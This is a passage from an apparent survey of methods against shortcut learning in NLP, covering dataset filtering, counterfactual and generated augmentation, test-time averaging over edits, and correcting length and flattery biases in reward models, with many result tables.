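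Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation, and argue only that it can't remove all of them. In practice, filters also stop far short of the complete balancing that would do harm. AFLite with τ = 0.75 stops while many examples are still fairly predictable, and a model trained on the ambiguous third of SNLI reached 92.2% accuracy on the ordinary test. However, human accuracy fell by ten points on filtered SNLI, which suggests that a strict filter starts to remove or distort the task itself.

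The disagreement about defaults depends partly on what the dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a deployed film-review classifier should use the word "amazing", since it usually signals a positive review, but they want to balance the word across labels when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

### Amplifying the bias

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that if filtering only hides the remaining shortcuts, researchers should evaluate models using data where the shortcuts are stronger. They remove the conflicting examples they can identify from the training set and the aligned ones from the test set. They propose this as an evaluation and don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

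They identify conflicting examples by low confidence on a data map, by low confidence from a model that sees only part of the input, or by clustering. The clustering method groups examples by a fine-tuned model's representations and treats an example as conflicting if its label differs from the most common label in its cluster. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy after the clustering method removed 21% of MNLI's training examples and 18% of QQP's.

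| Training data | MNLI, ordinary test | MNLI, conflicting test | HANS, non-entailed | QQP, conflicting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90.4 | 71.9 | 56.5 | 73.5 |
| Random subset of equal size | 90.3 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 71.8 |
| Aligned examples only | 88.4 | 50.5 | 2.9 | 31.3 |

The ordinary MNLI score, averaged over all three ways of choosing the aligned examples, hardly changed even though the model lost almost all its ability to resist the overlap shortcut. The effect also appeared on Adversarial NLI, whose examples crowd workers wrote to defeat models. Accuracy on its conflicting examples fell from 44.3% to 12.3%, which supports the claim that shortcuts persist in data designed to contain fewer of them.

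Reif and Schwartz then applied two remedies to the aligned-only training sets. Keeping the most ambiguous third of examples raised accuracy on the conflicting MNLI test from 50.5% to 51.4%, and reweighting with a small-sample biased model instead raised it to 50.7%. On QQP the gains were 1.2 and 1.8 points. Neither remedy can supply evidence that the training data lack. Reweighting and the product of experts have the same limit whenever the shortcut is always right.

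However, the experiment is a weak argument against filtering ordinary data, because it removes the examples that a filter would try to keep. Putting back 20% of the removed examples closed about half of the gap, which supports choosing data carefully. Reif and Schwartz emphasize that accuracy then rose slowly and had not fully recovered when 70% of the examples were back. They conclude that curation helps but that better training methods are also necessary. Some of the conflicting test examples may also have wrong labels, particularly in the version based on a data map, and no training method could get those right.

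### Hard examples without label errors

If the hard region is less useful because it contains wrong labels, hard examples should be more useful in a dataset that has none. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on two computer-generated datasets, CFQ and COGS. In both, the model translates sentences into a formal language and is tested on new combinations of familiar parts. Because the output is a sequence, the researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

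| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Easy third | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7 | 3.3 |
| Hard third | 36.6 | 53.5 |

Here, training on the hard third worked much better than training on the ambiguous third, and on COGS it also worked better than using the full data. On CFQ, training on the hardest half scored 42.5%, compared with 37.7% for the full dataset. These results fit the explanation based on label errors but don't establish it, because the task, the measure of confidence and the lack of pretraining also differ from the 2020 experiments. The measure of confidence matters a great deal for ambiguous examples. When İnce and colleagues instead used the overlap between the model's output and the correct output, training on the ambiguous third of COGS scored 26.7%.

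### Separating the shortcut from the task

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, criticise the use of one score per example. On Waterbirds, a common-looking bird can seem harder than an unusual one only because its background is wrong. They prove a version of this in a simplified model of training. Let α be the share of aligned examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and of the task feature. If

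β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

then there is an early period of training in which the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of an even guess, on every aligned example and above it on every conflicting one. With 95% aligned examples, the shortcut only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the task feature. A score that follows the loss then mostly records whether the shortcut is right.

The score is partly useful for filtering against shortcuts because it finds the examples that conflict with the shortcut. But it can't rank the examples that align with the shortcut by how much a model can learn about the task from them. Fazla and Hashemi cite evidence that this ranking matters for pruning. Even a few examples with a simple shortcut and a difficult task feature can make a model rely mainly on the shortcut, so removing those few could help more than removing many easy examples.

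Their method computes two scores with two models:

1. Train a biased model. After each epoch, give every example the weight exp(−ℓ_i / median loss), where ℓ_i is its loss, so that the examples already learned count more.
2. Freeze the biased model and train a second model in what is essentially a product of experts with it, which pushes the second model towards the task feature.
3. Add up each example's loss over the epochs, separately for each model. The first total estimates how hard the shortcut is to learn from that example, and the second how hard the task feature is.
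4. Use both scores to select a subset, and train a new model on it in the ordinary way.

The accumulated loss takes less computation than a memorisation score and is used in its place. A memorisation score measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. With 10% of Waterbirds, or about 480 images, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training. Waterbirds suits a small subset because pretraining on ImageNet already supplies most of the features the task needs. The method also removes much of the practical difference between changing the training and changing the data, since the user trains normally on an ordinary dataset but needs a biased model and an ensemble to choose it.

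### Filtering for wrong labels

A data map can also be used in the opposite way, to remove the examples with the lowest confidence and keep the easy ones. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) did this in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* because they were looking for label errors. They fine-tuned a Russian BERT on three datasets and measured class-averaged F1 on ordinary test data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Share removed | All data | Data-map filter | Random removal |
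|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 9.3% | 93.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Acceptability of sentences | 8,524 | 14.5% | 66.4 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| Entailment | 2,337 | 11.0% | 64.4 | 64.4 | 58.5 |

The filter beat random removal each time but never improved on the full data. A competing method, Confident Learning, flags an example when models that did not train on it confidently predict another label. It gained 1.3 points on the entailment data and lost points on the other two datasets. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

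The study has no out-of-distribution test, so it can't show whether filtering reduces reliance on shortcuts. It does show a risk in treating low confidence as a sign of a bad label. In the acceptability data, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed examples came from the less common class, "unacceptable", and the researchers did not check by hand how many were mislabelled. In a dataset with a strong shortcut, the same rule could delete the counterexamples the model needs to unlearn the shortcut.

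## Adding counterfactual and generated examples

Filtering can only select from the examples already in a dataset, so it helps little when a word such as "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, as it does in SNLI. Adding new examples can fill such gaps. Researchers either create counterfactual examples by editing existing ones so that a different label becomes correct, or generate entirely new examples and discard those that repeat the shortcut.

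### How an edit weakens a shortcut

The table shows an invented pair in the style of SNLI, with three small edits that each change the label.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A boy is swimming in a large pool. | Nobody is in the pool. | contradiction |
| Edit 1 | A large pool is empty. | Nobody is in the pool. | entailment |
| Edit 2 | A boy is walking towards a large pool. | Nobody is in the pool. | neutral |
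| Edit 3 | A boy is swimming in a large pool. | Somebody is in the pool. | entailment |

An edit weakens a shortcut only if the shortcut is in the text that the edit leaves unchanged. Edits 1 and 2 keep the hypothesis, so across the original and these two copies, "nobody" occurs once with each label and no longer predicts any of them. Edit 3 keeps the premise and does the same for the premise's words, but it removes "nobody" from the entailed copy, so the word still occurs only with contradiction.

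The editor needs to know what makes the label correct, but not which of the unchanged words are shortcuts. Someone building a biased model by hand needs to know the shortcuts instead.

The effect also depends on how many examples are edited. Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Adding a reversed copy of every review gives 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with the word. Adding reversed copies of only 10 random reviews would typically give 82 negative and 28 positive, so about 75% of the reviews with "horror" would still be negative.

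### Edits written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make such edits. For film reviews, workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For SNLI, some workers rewrote the hypothesis and others rewrote the premise, once to fit each of the two other labels. Three more workers checked each new pair. About 1,670 original pairs yielded 6,664 edited ones for training. Workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence, and the study cost $10,778.

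The next table gives BERT-base's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test and on test pairs that workers edited in the same way.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| The same pairs with their edits (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

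The edits helped most on edited premises, where BERT trained on the set with edits scored ten points higher than BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs. They also weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A recurrent network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the set with edits. Always guessing the most common label scores 34.7%. But ordinary pairs helped more on the ordinary test, and the edited tests came from the same procedure as the edited training data.

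In sentiment tests on text from other sources, BERT trained on 1,700 reviews and their edits scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on the same number of unedited reviews, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. In a linear classifier, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped being strong predictors once the training data included the edits.

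Edited reviews help less when they make up a small share of the training data, as the arithmetic above suggests. A recurrent network trained on equal numbers of original and edited reviews scored 92.0% on edited reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues added the same 1,700 edits to 19,000 original reviews, it scored 79.5%. BERT's score fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%.

### The case against human edits

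For natural language inference, the benefit disappears on data from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested the models on MNLI. Adding the edits to the originals improved median accuracy, but the model did no better than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

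A likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The set with edits had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example. They still recommend edits for building tests.

The edits also did some harm. One diagnostic test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing any label. The model trained with edits did worse on this test than both other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Edit 3 shows how this can happen. Kaushik and colleagues list adding or removing a negation among the common changes to hypotheses, and "no" was one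 of the ten words that workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace such failures to edits that cover too few features. Counterfactual editing weakens a model's reliance on whatever the editor leaves unchanged, including legitimate evidence. Suppose workers always turn entailment into contradiction by changing the action, so that "A man reads outdoors" becomes "A man sleeps outdoors". The location then matches the premise under both labels, so comparing locations is less useful for predicting the label. If workers also make their edits in predictable ways, the words they favour become new shortcuts.

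Counterfactual examples may still be useful despite these results, since they did better in the equal-size comparison for sentiment. But new methods need more varied edits or a more precise target, and a fair test must compare them with the same amount of ordinary data.

### Syntactic templates

Templates can target one known shortcut precisely. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used them to test why BERT fails on HANS. If BERT already represents syntax but MNLI never shows that syntax matters for inference, a few examples of one construction should also help with others. If BERT doesn't represent the relevant syntax, it should need many examples of each construction.

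Their most effective template takes an MNLI hypothesis as the new premise and swaps its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled neutral. Some labels are wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set.

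With the largest set, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On pairs that swap subject and object, 405 examples were enough for a perfect score, but 101 gave 53%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the template never produces, such as relative clauses (from 33% to 83%) and prepositional phrases (from 41% to 89%). Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not help, so the syntactic change itself mattered.

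Accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and only 1% when the template itself produced passives. Accuracy improved less on the subsequence heuristic, and it fell on pairs where overlap gives the right answer. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had most of the syntax it needed but may lack a good representation of passives. Their method needs far fewer added examples than the 30,000 HANS-like pairs that McCoy and colleagues used in 2019, although those nearly solved HANS. Someone still has to know the shortcut and write a template against it.

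### AutoCAD

AutoCAD replaces both the crowd worker and the template with trained models. Wen and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on the original data. For each example it classifies correctly, measure how strongly its output for the correct label responds to each word, and mask the words with the strongest influence.
2. Train T5-large, a model that fills gaps in text, to restore the masked words given the rest of the text and the label.
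3. Give T5 a different label and let it fill the gaps again.
4. Keep the result only if the classifier from step 1 predicts the new label.

The influence of word piece i is the size of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to e_i, the vector that represents it, divided by the total over all n pieces:

s_i = ‖∇_{e_i} P(y | x)‖ / Σ_j ‖∇_{e_j} P(y | x)‖

Here, P(y | x) is the classifier's output for the correct label y. A word's score is the highest score among its pieces.

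In step 2, T5 could ignore the label and rely on the surrounding text. The loss therefore has a second term, called unlikelihood, which penalises T5 for restoring the original words when it receives a wrong label:

L = −Σ_t log P(z_t | c, y) − α Σ_{ŷ≠y} Σ_t log(1 − P(z_t | c, ŷ))

Here z_t is the t-th masked token, c is the unmasked text together with the earlier filled-in tokens, ŷ is a wrong label, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the share of outputs that changed the label on SNLI from 42% to 69%. When T5 learned with randomly chosen gaps instead, the share was 48%.

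AutoCAD's edits are surprisingly varied for a gap-filling model. For a premise about men riding bicycles in a line and a hypothesis that they ride together, it produced "The men are professionals" (neutral) and "The men riding horses" (contradiction). It also rewrote the premise to place the men in a crowded cafe.

Wen and colleagues used 20,000 SNLI pairs as the original data and compared AutoCAD with adding the human edits. The table gives accuracy on the matched part of MNLI and on human-edited SNLI pairs.

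| Model | MNLI: no edits | Human edits | AutoCAD | Edited SNLI: no edits | Human edits | AutoCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT-large | 69.3 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 68.3 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.1 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 76.3 |

AutoCAD matched or beat the human edits on MNLI with every model, though its lead was small with RoBERTa. Making ten edits per example instead of one raised BERT-base's MNLI accuracy further, to 72.4%, which fits the view that variety matters. But AutoCAD can edit all 20,000 pairs, while people had edited fewer than 2,000, so its results against the human edits don't show that its individual edits are better. Wen and colleagues also compared AutoCAD with synonym replacement and back-translation, but not with 20,000 additional ordinary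 SNLI pairs, a test that the human edits had failed.

Another weakness is that the classifier learned the shortcuts in the original data. If it treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, it may reject correct entailment examples that contain "nobody", which are the ones the training set lacks. Starting only from examples the classifier gets right reduces this risk in step 1 but doesn't remove it in step 4.

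Other generation methods address the objections to human edits in different ways. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allows larger changes than minimal edits, so the new text is more varied but still resembles the original. In some sentiment settings, these examples worked better than human-written ones. *CORE* (2022) retrieves related text before editing, and its experiments include the missing control, a comparison with the same number of ordinary in-domain examples.

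### Edits by large language models

Large language models can follow instructions that once required crowd workers. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used them to target the two-word phrases that give away SNLI labels. A score ranks each phrase w for each label l:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) · log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

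"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8. "In the" is far more frequent, but only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions, so it scores below 2.5. Without the first logarithm, "in the" would have the highest score.

GPT-5-mini then made a small change to the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged, as in Edits 1 and 2. Entailment became contradiction, contradiction became entailment, and neutral pairs became one or the other. Two language models checked each edited pair, and only pairs that both accepted were kept. This produced 14,631 edited pairs for training, alongside their 14,631 originals.

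Román Jaimes used these pairs to fine-tune ELECTRA-small, a small language model already trained on SNLI. Fine-tuning on them alone made the model lose some of its ability on the ordinary task. Dynamic balanced sampling avoids this by adding an equal number of random SNLI pairs and drawing a new sample for each of the three epochs. In the last column of the table, a pair of examples counts as correct only if the model labels both the original and its edit correctly.

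| Training | Ordinary SNLI | Originals and edits | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edits only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary data recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. It isn't clear that drawing a new sample each time matters, because the study didn't compare this with using a fixed sample. The evidence for robustness is also narrow, because the test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits. The study didn't test on another dataset, the setting where the human edits had shown no advantage.

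The procedure also leaves part of the shortcut in place. Among the originals and edits, half the examples with "nobody is" are labeled contradiction and half entailment. SNLI has three labels, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out neutral, although Román Jaimes calls the even split chance level. Clark and colleagues' Excluder test showed that models can exploit clues that rule out a label. Producing one edit for each of the other two labels, as Kaushik and colleagues did, would remove this clue.

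### Generating a dataset and filtering it

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generated new examples instead of editing existing ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large to generate a premise, a label and a hypothesis in that order, with an unlikelihood term like AutoCAD's to make the hypothesis fit the label. They used RoBERTa-large, trained on the original data, to remove generated examples whose label it assigned a low probability.

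GPT-2 had learned the shortcuts as well, so adding its output directly would have strengthened them. Wu and colleagues therefore applied a filter based on the z-statistic, which measures how far a feature's labels depart from an even split:

1. Start with an empty dataset, or with a seed dataset that the new examples should balance.
2. For each label, find the features with the highest z-statistics in the dataset so far. The candidates are words and word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.
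3. Take a new batch and reject every example that combines a label with one of that label's features. Add the rest.
4. Return to step 2 until no examples remain.

At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the examples generated for SNLI. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to imitate accepted examples and avoid the biased features in rejected ones. For each dataset, training the generator took about 24 hours on one A100 processor, and generating the examples took another 35 hours.

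They combined the generated examples with the original data in several ways. One version keeps all the original examples and adds the generated ones that pass the filter, which roughly doubles the size of SNLI and MNLI. Another also filters the original examples. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy. In the table, "hard" means the test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and "MNLI" means the matched test set.

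| Training | SNLI | Hard SNLI | MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.45 | 80.34 | 84.11 | 75.88 | 54.36 |
| Original plus generated | 90.67 | 81.78 | 85.12 | 78.60 | 62.57 |
| Filtered original plus generated | 88.08 | 82.82 | 83.41 | 79.19 | 67.69 |
| Product of experts, original data | 90.25 | 82.92 | 84.69 | 77.54 | 63.40 |
| Product of experts, new data | 87.65 | 84.48 | 85.38 | 80.03 | 68.75 |

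Filtering the original data gave more robustness but cost in-distribution accuracy. Keeping it all gave smaller gains on the robustness tests without that cost.

The last row combines the two families of remedies, using the filtered originals for SNLI and all the originals for MNLI and HANS. On hard SNLI, the new data alone added 2.5 points, the product of experts alone 2.6, and the two together 4.1, so the benefits mostly add up. Ordinary SNLI accuracy fell by 2.8 points, nearly all of it because of the new data. On MNLI, the combination improved both the hard and the ordinary scores. It also scored higher on HANS than the filtered data alone, but the difference is well within the spread between runs, and each product-of-experts result comes from a single run.

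Stronger models benefited less. With RoBERTa-large, the new data raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS and from 85.4% to 85.7% on hard MNLI.

The filter can only balance features on its list, although the hypothesis-only BERT covers many cues that nobody has named. The step that removes improbable labels relies on a model trained on the biased data, a weakness it shares with AutoCAD's final check.

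### Averaging over edits at test time

Edits can also help a model that has finished training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change the shortcut in each test input and leave the rest alone, which is the opposite of an edit that changes the label. They then average the model's predictions over the edited copies:

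f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(τ(x, s))

- s runs over the possible values of the shortcut, such as "man" and "woman".
- τ(x, s) is a copy of the input x with the shortcut set to s.
- M is the model's probability for label 1.
- w_s(x) is the weight of that copy. The weights sum to one.

Every input gets the same set of copies, so the result no longer depends on the shortcut value in the original text, as long as the weights don't depend on it either.

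To choose the weights, Matton and colleagues assume that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent once the label is known, as Clark and colleagues did for the product of experts. If the model has learned the training distribution exactly, then

logit M(τ(x, s)) = logit f*(x) + λ(s)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), f*(x) is the best prediction from the relevant content alone, and λ(s) = log[P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]. The shortcut therefore shifts every prediction by a fixed amount.

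Suppose a model must tell paralegals from attorneys, and in its training data 95% of paralegals are women and 95% of attorneys are men. The content of one biography makes "paralegal" 70% likely, but the model gives that label a probability of 98% if the person is a woman and 11% if the person is a man. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 54%, which is too low. The averages still rank biographies in the right order, because the average rises with the probability based on content alone.

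Recovering 0.70 requires weighting each copy by how often its gender accompanied such content in training, which here is 0.68 for the woman and 0.32 for the man. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each copy's text. The Select-CTTA procedure uses the estimates if they pass three checks on unlabelled test data, and equal weights otherwise.

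They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. One task was the occupation example. The other was to judge solutions to maths problems, where the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. They fine-tuned the models on data with a 95% shortcut, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a random example with label 1 ranks above a random one with label 0, averaged over the six models. "All tokens" means fine-tuning covered the input text as well as the answer.

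| Method | Maths, all tokens | Maths, answer only | Occupation, all tokens | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Without edits, the models mostly followed the shortcut and ranked examples worse than chance. For occupations, averaging over edits roughly matched fine-tuning on balanced data, without retraining. For maths with answer-only fine-tuning, averaging scored well below fine-tuning on balanced data (0.676 against 0.791). The models probably learned less of the task because the shortcut was strong. Editing the input can remove the shortcut's effect, but it can't add knowledge the models never acquired. When the training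 data had no shortcut, averaging with equal weights reached 0.783.

The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned, raising AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths and from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations. But it reduces accuracy where the shortcut still holds. On maths problems where the user's opinion was as reliable as in training, the models fine-tuned on all tokens scored 0.961 without edits and 0.725 with Select-CTTA.

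The user must know the shortcut and all its values, and must have an editor that changes nothing else. A simple rule can replace an opinion sentence, but changing gender throughout a biography required Claude Opus. The rules that *UNMASK* finds could identify the shortcut for some text tasks, but they don't provide the editor. The occupation results may also overstate how well the method works. Real biographies of male paralegals are scarce, so the same editor had to create at least 228 of the 276 in the reversed test, which makes the results weaker evidence about biographies that people wrote.

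## Applying both families to large language models and reward models

All of these remedies except averaging over edited copies at test time need adapting for large language models. Researchers designed most of them for classifiers with a few labels, whereas a language model writes free text, so the shortcut may be a cue in the prompt or a property of the answer, such as its length or a flattering tone. Just Train Twice and the two-stage product of experts also require repeated training runs, which take far more compute with a model of several billion parameters.

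### Length as a shortcut in reward models

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other answer and r is the score. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. A reward model is therefore a two-class classifier of pairs, so many of the earlier methods apply to it too.

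Length is the shortcut researchers have studied most. A pair of answers is an aligned example if people preferred the longer one, and a conflicting example if they preferred the shorter one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a test set in which 58% of pairs were aligned. This is a weak correlation, but reinforcement learning can magnify it, because the language model moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. In *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a language model trained with an ordinary reward model gave longer and longer answers throughout training.

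Length is only partly a shortcut, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A reward model whose scores don't correlate with length may therefore have lost some useful information.

### A small expert for length

Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together as a product of experts. The main expert had 7 billion parameters and the biased one 560 million. They pushed the biased expert towards using length indirectly, by giving it a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its representation of each input token. The noise obscures what the words mean but not how many there are. After training, they discarded the biased expert and used the main one to train the language model.

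The table shows how much longer the average answer became during reinforcement learning and the correlation between length and reward. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Language model | Growth, ordinary reward model | Growth, product of experts | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 2% | 1% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | 7% | 4% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
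| Alpaca | 34% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The method removed about half the growth or more, but the correlations fell only modestly. Human judges preferred Alpaca's answers after product-of-experts training to those after ordinary training 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred them to Alpaca's answers before any reinforcement learning 54.2% of the time.

The biased expert may not isolate length well. When Shen and colleagues compared model sizes, its accuracy was always within a percentage point of the main expert's. It scored 56.4% against the main expert's 57.1% at 560 million parameters, and 66.7% against 67.5% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer answer would score 58% on Zhao and colleagues' test set, which comes from the same source of preference data. The 7.1-billion-parameter biased expert has therefore probably learned some of what people value, and training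 the two experts as a product would make the main expert less likely to learn it.

### Learning the length curve

Zhao and colleagues instead give the biased model nothing but the length. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it picks up the length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. It learns a curve, r̂(length), that correlates as strongly as possible with the scores.
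3. Continue training the reward model on the ordinary loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, the size of the correlation between its scores and the curve. Every eight steps, switch between updating the reward model and updating the curve.

Earlier methods assumed that reward rises linearly with answer length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per token, and another, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. But the fitted curve rose almost linearly only up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes declining slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the scores of longer answers after the length bonus had stopped growing.

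The table gives the reward models' accuracy on aligned and conflicting pairs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, all | Aligned | Conflicting | Gemma2-9B, all | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

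Overall accuracy barely changes because the gain on conflicting pairs offsets the loss on aligned ones. As with HANS, seeing the effect requires reporting the two groups separately.

Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained language models directly on the new labels. With bias fitting, Qwen's answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 with the ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and Gemma's rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. These results favour the whole method over ODIN and the penalty, but they don't isolate the benefit of using a curve, because the methods also differ in other ways.

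### Removing length from the representation

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, act on the reward model's internal representation. Their objective uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so unlike an ordinary correlation it also captures relations that are not linear. The reward model should maximise

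I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ I(preference; b)

where b records which of the two answers is longer and λ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can compute these terms exactly for a large network. The ordinary pair loss stands in for the first, and a small classifier supplies an estimate of the second. The classifier sees the difference H_i between the representations of the two answers in pair i and predicts b_i. With B pairs in a batch, the penalty is

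(1/B) Σ_i [ log q(b_i | H_i) − (1/B) Σ_j log q(b_j | H_i) ]

where q is the classifier's probability. Suppose the longer answer is the preferred one in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives the correct value of b a probability of 0.9 every time, the penalty is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) ≈ 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails, so this is a form of adversarial training.

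With Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest of any method compared, including the product of experts, but it is still strong. Some of the correlation may be legitimate if the better answers in the test tend to be longer.

The language model trained with this reward model wrote answers of 679 tokens on average, compared with 754 for the baseline. Its average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills was 66.2%, against 63.1% with the product of experts. When training started from a weaker language model, the scores were 59.3% and 57.9%.

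The same method can target flattery. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of their training pairs, and in 70% of those cases they added it to the preferred answer. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which only the worse answer had the phrase. Accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model and 88.6% for one corrected for flattery, but only 84.4% for one corrected for both length and flattery. When the phrase was in 80% of training pairs, the joint correction kept most of the gain: accuracy was 79.7% with ordinary training, 86.2% with the flattery correction and 85.1% with the joint correction.

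### Several shortcuts in one loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, designed their method, PRISM, for several shortcuts from the start. Simple rules measure each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. The loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)²

K = Σ_j α_j exp(−(Φ_j(y_w) − Φ_j(y_l))² / ω_j²)

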